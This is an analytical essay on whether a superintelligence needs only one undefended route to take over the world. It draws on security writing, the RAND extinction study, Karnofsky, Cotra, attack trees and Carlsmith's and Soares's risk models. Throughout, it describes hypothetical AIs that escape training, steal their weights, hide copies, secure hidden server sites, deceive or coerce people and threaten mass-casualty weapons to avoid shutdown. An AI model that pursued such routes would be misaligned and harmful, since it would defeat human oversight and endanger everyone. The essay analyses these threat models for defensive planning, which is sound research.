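# The weakest-link argument: does a superintelligence need only one undefended route to takeover?

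## The argument and its four premises

The weakest-link argument is an objection to protecting the world from a hostile artificial intelligence by making society harder to attack. A government might, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay for better software in hospitals and banks, post guards at power stations and train officials to recognise manipulation. According to the argument, a superintelligence that wanted control could try disease, computer networks, money, persuasion or physical force, and defenders would have to block every route because it needs only one to succeed. On this view, partial defense is worth little or nothing, because the attacker will use whatever the defenders left open.

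A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion. A takeover means that such an AI gains lasting control of the world against human wishes. An AI could kill a great many people and wreck an economy without taking over, since it could still end up switched off. Hardening means making society's systems, buildings and institutions harder to attack, whatever the AI's goals are. It differs from alignment, which is the attempt to give an AI goals that people can live with.

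A route is a way for the attacker to achieve all or part of its goal, such as releasing a pathogen, breaking into a network or persuading an official. A requirement is something the attacker must achieve whichever route it takes. For example, an AI would have to keep electricity flowing to its hardware whether it won by plague or by blackmail. A gap is a flaw that leaves a route open. A layer is one of several defenses on the same route, all of which the attacker must get through.

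Much of the dispute is about whether a given defense adds a second layer to the same route or protects a different one. A burglar has to pick two locks if they are on the same door, but only the easier one if they are on separate doors, in which case the money spent on the better lock is wasted.

### Where the saying comes from

The best-known wording of the idea that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time, comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), a terrorist group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984 the IRA bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying for her party's conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher was unhurt. In a statement that day, the IRA admitted to bad luck and added, "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be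 lucky always." The statement appears in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* and in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016).

The bombing bears this out only in part, because the IRA got past the defenses but that wasn't enough to win. Patrick Magee had hidden the bomb behind a bath panel on the sixth floor more than three weeks earlier. Before Thatcher arrived, a police officer with a dog searched her suite and other rooms on the first floor, but nobody searched the floors above. Thatcher survived, having left her bathroom about two minutes before falling masonry wrecked it. The following June, police arrested Magee and the rest of his unit and found their list of further targets.

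The IRA's claim was also about time. It expected to try again, and a defender who faces enough attempts will eventually fail to stop one. The computer security version is mostly about the number of openings a network has at any one moment, since the intruder can choose among them. The argument about superintelligence draws more on the computer security version, because an AI whose first attempt failed might not get another.

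Security professionals call their version of the argument the defender's dilemma. TaoSecurity's blog post *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) assumes that every reader knows the dilemma, which it takes to be that an intruder who breaks into one machine can usually go on to compromise the whole organisation. The phrase is also the title of a report for the research institute RAND, *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015). The New York Cyber Task Force's reasons for the attacker's advantage, as listed by The Cipher Brief, include the openness of the internet's design, a market that often rewards bad software, and the fact that an attacker "must find but one of possibly multiple vulnerabilities".

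The saying is still in use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) gives it the logical form "OR-of-ANDs", in which an attacker needs only one of several paths, but every step on that path has to work. An attack tree, a diagram of the steps toward an attacker's goal, has the same form.

People in the field rarely took this as a reason to give up. The US National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) states in its chapter *Concepts of Information Security* that even a sound system with watchful managers and users "cannot be free of all possible vulnerabilities." The council advised managing the remaining risk with audits, backups and recovery procedures.

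Others in the field reject the saying. A writer in Security Magazine calls it demoralizing and incorrect. Security Boulevard's *Time to Retire a Cybersecurity Cliché* (2021) takes it to its logical conclusion, that defenders are bound to fail whatever they do, and then argues that the attacker's single success is really a series of successes. The attacker has to research the target, find the best way in and then compromise it, all of which takes skill.

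TaoSecurity's reply concerns what happens after the break-in. The post describes an "Intruder's Dilemma", in which someone inside a network leaves many traces and the defender needs to notice only one to start responding. The defender still has to know where and when to look, which the post describes as the hard part. Both replies are based on experience with human intruders, who get tired and make mistakes, and it isn't obvious how much of either would apply to something far more capable.

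### Who applies it to superintelligence

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) give the fullest statement of the argument as applied to AI in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay for the Existential Risk Observatory. They ask whether AI that reliably follows its operators' intentions could protect the world from another AI powerful enough to take over. They write that offense has often won historically because of a "many-to-one" problem, in which defense must secure many vulnerabilities while offense needs a single success. According to what they call the single domain theorem, if offense can beat defense in just one domain, and victory in that domain is enough for takeover, then "offense breaks defense in its entirety."

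Logically, this is close to true by definition. If winning in some domain is enough for takeover, then an AI that wins there has taken over, however well the defenders did elsewhere. The substantive question is whether winning in any one domain would be enough, and Barten and Martin are candid about how little anyone knows about that. They suggest long-term planning, manipulating humans, hacking and inventing new technology as domains that might matter. They say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in any of them, though they find it plausible that making an extraordinarily deadly bioweapon would be enough.

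In the illustration, an AI escapes from its training environment, convinces someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless humanity obeys. Defenders could stop this by blocking any one of these steps. Excellent defenses against financial fraud, for example, would not help unless the AI needed stolen money for one of them.

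Barten and Martin still recommend defense, using a "Swiss cheese" approach that layers several imperfect defenses so that each covers the holes in the next. They call the overall balance between attack and defense uncertain. In a table they describe as speculative, they rate biology as currently favouring the attacker strongly and cyber moderately, while physical defense depends on context and persuasion is mostly unclear. They add that a defensive AI would be further handicapped by having to obey the law, whereas a hostile one could break into servers and pay people with stolen money. But the defensive AI would have legal access to funds, staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

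They also tell a story in which the layers work. A fictional AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then starts hiding copies of itself in connected systems. Network monitors detect an odd rise in encrypted traffic, separate monitors detect the computing power going into self-copying, and human operators cut the AI off in time. The story is a reasonable picture of layered defense, but it covers only one route, which the monitors happened to be watching. If the same AI had got what it wanted by talking to a minister, the traffic analysis might have shown nothing.

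PauseAI, which opposes building superintelligent systems at all, applies the argument only to computer security. Its *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* says that attackers "only need to find one vulnerability", while defenders must find all of them. PauseAI is also pessimistic about biology, but for a different reason, because a virus copies itself while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. It is fairly hopeful about fake media, since digital signatures might let people tell real recordings from forgeries. For technologies not yet invented, PauseAI says that we have no idea what is coming or how to defend against it.

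Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, implies the argument but does not quite make it. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky 2022) is mainly about alignment and does not set out to criticize hardening. But he holds that a sufficiently powerful AI with any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" on the world would not find it difficult to gain overwhelming power. In his example, the AI emails DNA sequences to a firm that ships back proteins, then bribes or persuades someone to mix them, which starts the construction of microscopic machines that kill everybody at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do. On his view, a government that stopped the mail-order step would presumably have blocked one of the AI's less impressive options.

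Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, the institute's president, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They too imply the argument, and they make it considerably harder to answer. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, they liken humanity's position to that of "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army, partly because a superintelligence could find strategies that no human can currently anticipate. If they are right about that, the winning route is probably one that nobody has listed, and a program that works through a list of known routes would never get to it. (On the web page for their chapter *We'd Lose*, the wording is milder: trying to counter or contain superintelligent AIs is a "dicey affair".)

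Kraus answers with the book's own story. A superhuman AI named Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, then gets into biology labs, starts a pandemic, and only afterwards improves itself into a superintelligence. Kraus treats each obstacle as a chance to stop Sable. Tighter security at AI companies and biology labs might have prevented the theft and the pandemic, respectively.

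Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Sable would have found another way round those obstacles. That reply is somewhat persuasive about a full superintelligence, but less so about Sable, which had to get past the obstacles before it became one, when it might not have been able to invent what a superintelligence could.

### The premises and the two conclusions

Written out, the argument has four premises:

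1. There are several routes, each of which is sufficient for a takeover.
2. At least one of those routes stays open, whatever the defenders manage to close.
3. The attacker finds the open route.
4. Nothing stops the attacker once it is under way.

If all four premises hold, the AI takes over, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The first is false if no single route is enough, or if every route depends on some requirement that the defenders could guard instead. The point about unlisted routes supports the second, since nobody can deliberately close a route they haven't thought of, though they might close it by accident if they guard a requirement it shares with known routes. Security Boulevard's reply, that a break-in takes a lot of skilled work, bears mainly on the third, and the Intruder's Dilemma bears on the fourth.

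People also draw two different conclusions from these premises. The strong conclusion is that defenders don't change the chance of a takeover unless they close every route, so closing nine out of ten open routes would make no difference. The weak conclusion is that closing nine would change the chance only a little.

Besides the four premises, the strong conclusion needs the tenth route to be as good for the attacker as the nine it lost. If the tenth is slower, less likely to work, or gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong, then closing the others did some good. The writers who apply the argument to AI mostly stop short of the strong conclusion, and Security Boulevard states it only to dispute it. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest, because the attacker they describe has an endless supply of unforeseen options and would lose little if the listed ones were closed.

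The weak conclusion is much easier to defend, but also much less damaging to a defense plan. In a comment under Barten and Martin's essay, Seth Herd argues that defenses of the kind favoured by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin would apply to human-level AI but not really to one that can strategize at a truly superhuman level. He calls them a stopgap, good for months to years of improved safety, but adds that they might be crucial for getting through that period. Somebody can therefore accept the weak conclusion and still want the defenses built, if the stakes are high enough or the extra time is useful enough. An objector who says that a plan "wouldn't stop a superintelligence" hasn't said whether the plan is useless or merely insufficient.

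Testing the first premise means working out what an attacker has to achieve, then drawing the routes as an attack tree. Testing the second means asking whether defenses fail together and whether anyone can close a route against a smarter opponent. The third premise depends on what it takes to find a gap, and the fourth depends on defenses aimed at the AI itself. The record of human attackers provides a partial check on the conclusion.

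## Deciding what the attacker has to achieve

Whether one route is enough depends on what the AI is trying to do. A single engineered pathogen might kill tens of millions of people, but it wouldn't keep a data center powered afterwards or stop a surviving government from sending soldiers to switch the machines off. Poor pandemic defenses are therefore evidence that an AI could cause a disaster. To take over, it would have to do several more things, which people might be able to prevent even after failing to stop the pathogen.

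Writers on the subject shift between four goals: killing a very large number of people, killing everyone, forcing people to obey by threatening them, and gaining lasting control. Only lasting control is a takeover, though any of the others might help an AI achieve it. The goals are hard to rank by difficulty. Killing everyone is in some respects harder than ruling them, since a ruler can still rely on their work.

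### Killing millions of people

The usual term for what an AI would need to take over is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for an AI to gain "complete world domination". In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala proposes a lower bar, a major strategic advantage, which an AI has when its advantages are "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He counts a risk as catastrophic if it might do serious damage worldwide and kill at least ten million people.

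Sotala introduced the lower bar because Bostrom's definition leaves out disasters that nobody would want to ignore. An AI that wrecked both civilization and itself would not have had a decisive advantage, since it would not end up dominating anything. Nor would an AI that attacked too early, killed hundreds of millions of people and then lost.

According to Sotala, a clever AI might attack before it is likely to win because it may have rivals. If two AIs are both preparing to take over and one waits, the other may act first, so each has a reason to act while its chances are poor, provided that waiting would make them worse. An AI might also not want to take over at all, and only want enough independence to survive a takeover by something stronger.

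For this goal, the AI needs a weapon and enough secrecy to use it. It has to keep running only until the attack no longer depends on it, which for a contagious disease could be the moment of release. The weakest-link argument is most convincing here, because several routes could each plausibly be enough, and switching the AI off the next day would not reverse the deaths.

But an AI that can only just manage this is a different opponent from a superintelligence. Sotala stresses that an AI could be dangerous with a few "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation, while being unremarkable at everything else. An AI that was brilliant at biology but mediocre at hacking could not switch to hacking once someone had closed the biological route. He also points out that the skill an AI would need at biological warfare depends on how good the world's defenses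 are. Closing one route could therefore help a lot against such a specialist.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala had earlier come close to stating the weakest-link argument. He wrote that each of several pathways could be sufficient on its own, and that "they all need to be dealt with." But his pathways are ways for an AI to gain a decisive advantage in the first place. A new algorithm might suddenly make use of existing hardware, machines might design faster machines, AIs might design smarter AIs, or people might gradually hand more of society's work to AIs. Screening DNA orders would not block any of these, because hardening mostly limits what an AI could do once it had the advantage.

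### Killing everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Michael Vermeer and colleagues. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers' hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction, because survivors might rebuild the species.

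They picked nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and worked through how an AI might exploit each of them.

The team considered three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear launch. A government might give it a part in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make them, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. The team then assumed that it had somehow fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team could not find a plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

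The team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than that, a disease would have to kill all but about one person in two million. The team still judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill the people in them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility."

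Ordinary climate change failed the test, because people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than a year's plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report, as The Sociable quotes it, calls this "a true extinction threat" that might falsify the hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. An AI would have to organize chemical production on an enormous scale while evading international monitoring.

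In all the scenarios, the authors say that an AI would need the same four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as launch equipment or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

They conclude that an AI without all four would fail. If so, the claim that the attacker needs only one success fits extinction poorly. The AI may be free to choose its weapon, but it would still have to meet all four requirements, and defenders could concentrate on whichever one was easiest to stop it from meeting.

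The report also considers attacks that combine methods. For instance, a pathogen would not have to be more than 99 percent lethal if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centers. Each part of the attack becomes easier, but both parts have to work. Defenders could make the plan fail by keeping the AI away from the warheads, even if they did nothing about the pathogen.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, which also published Barten and Martin's essay, objected among other things that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. This is a fair objection to any reassurance drawn from the nuclear scenario, since a superintelligence might have a better weapon than warheads. It weakens the list of requirements less, because an AI with an unknown weapon would still need something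 to keep it running once everyone was dead.

### Keeping the machines running

A blog post from the research group AI Impacts makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky's picture of everybody dying at the same moment. It claims that "Murdering all humans is suicide" for an AI in anything like today's society. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The specialized chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Much of the knowledge involved is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organizations have struggled to copy it.

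These needs would not all arise at once. The electricity would presumably fail long before most of the chips did, so an AI would need power and repair crews almost immediately but could put off making chips for several years. This is easier than running a whole industrial economy from the first day, but still far beyond what today's machines can do unaided.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AIs, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The AIs must have the equipment as well as the skill. An AI that knew how to maintain a power station couldn't do the work if people had never given it robots. Cotra notes that AIs would need to reach this stage before killing everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us."

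One reply to the logistics argument is that the AI could wait until it had the robots. AI Impacts accepts this but thinks the AI would have to test its skills first, and that people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own grid far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. But the AI might not have to hide the tests. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own operations because it would be faster and cheaper, in which case people would pay for the tests and welcome the results.

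Estimates of how long that would take differ sharply. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years. He argues that human hands are still much better than robot hands and that robots are costly to repair. He also suggests that if every semiconductor worker vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

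Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on that unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs will be better at learning by trial and error. She adds that a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. That would make something like Yudkowsky's scenario viable again, with the same technology able to kill people and then replace their industry. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades too.

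Another reply is that the AI could keep some people working. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She worries that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall that far soon, because even if robots did 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest, and a great many jobs around the world are like this. AI Impacts similarly thinks that winning over everybody with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a few chosen people.

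The AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide happens among humans, but observes that an AI with no long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. An AI that didn't care about surviving could cause a catastrophe quite easily, but it could not achieve lasting control. Extinction would be harder to cause than a catastrophe because, if RAND is right about isolated communities, the AI would have to keep going long enough to hunt them down.

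### Forcing people to obey

The Existential Risk Observatory objects to RAND's analysis mainly because conquerors seldom kill everybody. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered because further resistance seemed pointless. The essay treats the loss of human control as the main danger, and once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

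This is a good reason not to treat RAND's study as an answer about takeover. But Rotterdam shows less about what it takes to control a country than the ratio implies. Germany had already invaded with an army when it bombed the city, and it then occupied the country with soldiers, police and officials. An AI with only the bombers would have needed some other way to govern the Netherlands.

Before making a threat, an AI would need a weapon that people believed it could use, or a very convincing bluff. It would also need servers that its victims could not find or did not dare to attack. Barten and Martin's fictional AI, which fires a weapon of mass destruction and threatens to fire again, meets the first condition fairly well, but the weapon is no use if somebody can cut the AI's power first. After making the threat, the AI has to state its demands, check that people are meeting them, and hold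 back when they do, since people who expect to die anyway have no reason to obey. It then has to keep the threat believable for as long as it wants obedience, while its victims have strong reasons to look for a way out.

If an AI depends on human workers, killing everyone would shut it down too, which makes its threat to do so less credible. The threat might still work, since nuclear states have deterred one another from a comparable position. The AI could also threaten something smaller.

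Partial defense can weaken coercion even when the route remains open, because the damage a weapon would do also affects how much people would give up to avoid it. Stockpiled vaccines and protective equipment might not prevent an AI from releasing a pathogen, but if they cut the expected deaths from a hundred million to one million, a government would have more reason to refuse the AI's demands.

### Gaining lasting control

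Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and hold on to power while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Unless people gave up control voluntarily, the AIs would need some way to stop those people from shutting them down.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, that AIs would not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity, by which he means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that the AIs have roughly human abilities and are, for whatever reason, working together against humanity. His case rests mainly on their numbers.

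Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same machines to run many copies. Karnofsky, drawing on an earlier report by Cotra, assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The operations used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to use it more efficiently, so their numbers might reach billions.

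Karnofsky accepts that people could respond by shutting down the few places that housed most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers, do research and build military equipment. They might persuade, blackmail or pay human allies to rent it for them, or secretly use a company's own servers while appearing to do its work. In time the headquarters could have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. The AIs could also spread themselves over several sites.

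Karnofsky thinks that restricting human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers would not remove the danger. A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some people and start making money, while looking to outsiders like a trading firm that rented a lot of computers.

The number of AIs strengthens Karnofsky's argument considerably. Hundreds of millions of skilled remote workers could plausibly supply the planning, research, hacking and persuasion that a takeover requires, even if none of them were brilliant. But until there were enough robots, the AIs would need people to install the servers and repair the power lines, and Karnofsky's story depends on allies who do this willingly, under threat or without knowing whom they work for. He lists ways the AIs might secure a headquarters and judges that such a large population would probably find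 one that worked, but he does not demonstrate this in detail.

If he is right about the headquarters, his many routes to power all require that people be unable to switch the AIs off. Until then, recruiting a minister, inventing a bioweapon or cornering a financial market would be of limited use to the AIs. Defenders could try to stop the AIs from meeting that requirement rather than guard every route, but the AIs would have several ways to meet it, and one hidden site might be enough. To keep control after winning, the AIs would also have to keep the power on, replace worn-out chips, and prevent revolts and rival AIs for as long as they meant to rule.

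| Requirement | Mass-casualty catastrophe | Human extinction | Coercion by threat | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of doing harm | Enough to kill ten million people | Enough to reach every surviving community | A believable threat, or a good bluff | Enough to overcome or deter resistance |
| Secrecy | Until the attack is under way | Until people can no longer stop it | Until the threat is ready | Until people can no longer shut the AI down |
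| Safety from shutdown | Until the attack can continue without the AI | Until the last survivors are dead | As long as the AI wants obedience | Permanently |
| Power, chips and repair | Nothing extra afterwards | From machines alone, if the AI is to survive | From people or machines | From people or machines, permanently |

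## Drawing the attack tree and putting numbers on it

An attack tree can show what an AI needs for lasting control and how it could meet each requirement. Adding numbers to the tree also gives a rough idea of how much a partial defense is worth.

### Opening a safe

Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), an article for programmers, teaches the method with the example of a thief who wants to open a safe. The analyst writes the goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath. The thief could pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with OR.

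Some of them have branches of their own. To learn the combination, the thief could find it written down or get it from the owner, for instance by bribery or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping takes two steps joined by AND, because the thief has to listen in and the owner also has to say the combination aloud.

The analyst then gives each entry at the bottom of the tree a value and works upward. In the simplest version, every entry is either possible or impossible. An OR is possible if anything under it is possible, and an AND only if everything under it is. With Schneier's made-up values, the only possible attacks on the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner.

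Costs are more informative. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest option, since the thief can choose, and an AND node costs the sum of its parts. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. He then supposes that this person gets a pay rise and would demand $80,000. The cheapest attack now costs $60,000, presumably for hiring thugs to make threats.

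The cheapest-option rule is a small example of the weakest-link argument. Part of the pay rise was wasted, because the person only needed to hold out for $60,000. But the rise still tripled the cost of opening the safe without closing any route, which is enough if the safe contains $50,000. It might not be enough against a superintelligence trying to take over the world, since money would hardly matter to it, unless the extra difficulty also meant more time or a greater risk of being noticed.

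Schneier stresses that the values depend on the attacker. Someone worried about bored graduate students can mostly ignore bribery and blackmail, but organized criminals will spend money and risk jail. A bank's attack tree for human thieves would need new values throughout if the attacker were a superintelligence, and probably new branches too.

He also draws a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. People worried about the length of its encryption keys, but an attacker could far more easily record what the victim typed or capture the screen while the message was open. Doubling the key length would have made almost no difference to security.

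### The arithmetic of independent routes

Nobody can price an attack by a superintelligence, but an analyst can still ask how likely each route is to be open. Call that probability p. If the routes are independent, meaning that finding out whether one is open gives no information about the others, the attacker's chance of success is:

- for an OR, 1 − Π(1 − p)
- for an AND, Πp

The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all the routes or steps. In the OR formula, each route is closed with probability 1 − p, so the product is the chance that all of them are closed. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one is open.

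Suppose there are five routes, each open with probability 0.2. The chance that they are all closed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the attacker has a 67 percent chance of finding at least one open. If the defenders close one route for certain, the attacker's chance falls to 59 percent. If each route is open with probability 0.9 instead, closing one barely lowers the attacker's chance, from 99.999 percent to 99.99 percent.

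| Routes closed, out of five | Attacker's chance if each remaining route is open with probability 0.2 | Attacker's chance if each remaining route is open with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 99.999% |
| One | 59% | 99.99% |
| Two | 49% | 99.9% |
| Three | 36% | 99% |
| Four | 20% | 90% |
| Five | 0% | 0% |

In the 0.2 column, each closure lowers the attacker's chance by more than the one before, from 8 percentage points for the first to 20 for the last. To see why, let R be the probability that every other route is closed. Closing a route lowers the attacker's chance from 1 − (1 − p)R to 1 − R, a difference of pR, so it helps exactly when that route would have been open and all the others are closed. R rises whenever the defenders better secure any other route, so closing a route is worth more when the others are better defended.

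The strong conclusion, that closing nine routes out of ten changes nothing, therefore holds only if the tenth route is certain to be open. The 0.9 column is probably closer to what pessimists have in mind. In that case, defenders who judged their work after two closures would see almost no benefit, and might give up before making the closures that mattered.

The OR formula also relies on the third premise, that the attacker finds the open route, because it counts every case with an open route as a success. In the first example, an attacker who could try only one of the five routes and didn't know which were open would succeed 20 percent of the time.

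### A tree for takeover

Suppose, a little more simply than in the table of requirements above, that an AI has to do three things and has four ways of doing each:

- overcome or deter resistance, with a pathogen, hijacked weapons, sabotaged networks or an armed human following
- avoid being switched off, by hiding copies of itself, winning a government's protection, seizing its own site or threatening retaliation
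- keep its machines powered and repaired, by hiring workers, coercing them, deceiving them or building robots

Suppose also that each of the twelve routes is independently open with probability 0.3. The AI then has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of meeting a given requirement. It needs all three, so its overall chance is 0.76³, or 44 percent.

Now suppose that defenders work on only one requirement and cut the probability for each of its four routes from 0.3 to 0.1. The AI's chance of meeting that requirement falls to 34 percent, and its overall chance of takeover falls by more than half, to 20 percent, even though no route is completely closed and the other eight are unchanged. Closing all four routes would reduce the overall chance to zero, however open the other eight were.

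The result depends heavily on the ANDs. If any one of the same twelve routes were enough for takeover, the AI would start with a 99 percent chance, and the same hardening of four routes would lower it only to 96 percent. Two people might therefore agree on each route's chance of success but disagree about whether hardening is futile or could halve the risk, because one thinks a single route leads to takeover and the other thinks it leads to only one part of it.

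Engineers call a set of events a minimal cut set if together they are enough to cause the outcome at the top of the tree and none of them can be left out. This tree has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 minimal cut sets, because the AI can combine any of four ways of overcoming resistance with any of four ways of avoiding shutdown and any of four ways of keeping the power on. The AI needs only one of the 64, but each includes a route under every requirement, so the defenders can block them all by closing the four routes under any one requirement.

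These numbers are illustrative and are not an estimate of the risk. Nobody has measured the probability that any of these routes is open, and the tree has three requirements with four routes each only for convenience. The example shows how the answer changes with the shape of the tree.

### Published trees of AI catastrophe

Safety engineers use a similar diagram, the fault tree, which starts from a failure such as a reactor meltdown instead of an attacker's goal. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault tree's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

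Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for an AI that improves itself into a superintelligence and seizes control. They joined six conditions by AND. The superintelligence has to be possible, and people have to build the AI that starts the process. Containment has to fail, and so do human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. The AI must not make its own goals safe or be deterred from acting on them. The tree has many ORs below these conditions. For example, the first AI might copy a whole human brain, have a new design, or be of some other kind they hadn't thought of.

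Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree because they considered too many of the values highly uncertain. In places they were even unsure whether to write AND or OR. One branch covers safety measures people might build into the AI beforehand, such as safe goals, stable goals and openness to later training. Disaster requires all of these measures to fail if any one would be enough, but only one to fail if the AI needs them all. They left this join marked "AND/OR?".

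That uncertainty can matter more than any of the individual probabilities. If four measures each fail with probability 0.3, the chance of disaster is less than 1 percent with an AND and 76 percent with an OR. The two are also easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Their next sentence restates this as the AI becoming superintelligent and then not being contained, which requires both failures.

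Their tree supports the general idea that an AI catastrophe has several necessary conditions, but it is less helpful about hardening. According to a footnote, the model leaves out containment measures taken by the rest of society, and the tree does not break down how an uncontained superintelligence would defeat the world. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six kinds of catastrophe step by step, including sudden loss of control, but also without probabilities.

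### Carlsmith's ANDs and Soares's ORs

The best-known numbers come from a dispute about whether AI risk as a whole follows an AND model, in which disaster needs every condition on a list, or an OR model, in which any one condition is enough. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Joseph Carlsmith as its example of the AND view and Nate Soares as its example of the OR view. Under the AND model, disaster cannot be more likely than the least likely condition, while under the OR model it is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

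Carlsmith was an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he made *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) public in April 2021. He is concerned with highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works. He gives six premises about what happens by 2070, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent).
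2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of them do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

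Multiplying these gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent. He had never put much weight on the exact figure, since low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent.

Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5 percent was "much too low". The following year he gave his own model in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022). He puts the chance of ruin above 90 percent within our lifetimes, because survival requires a lot of things to go right and failing at any of them is enough for ruin. In his model, the world has to be in a state where somebody can use AI to make things safe. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment in time. The organization that gets there first has to recognise a real solution, notice warning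 signs and avoid leaking the technology.

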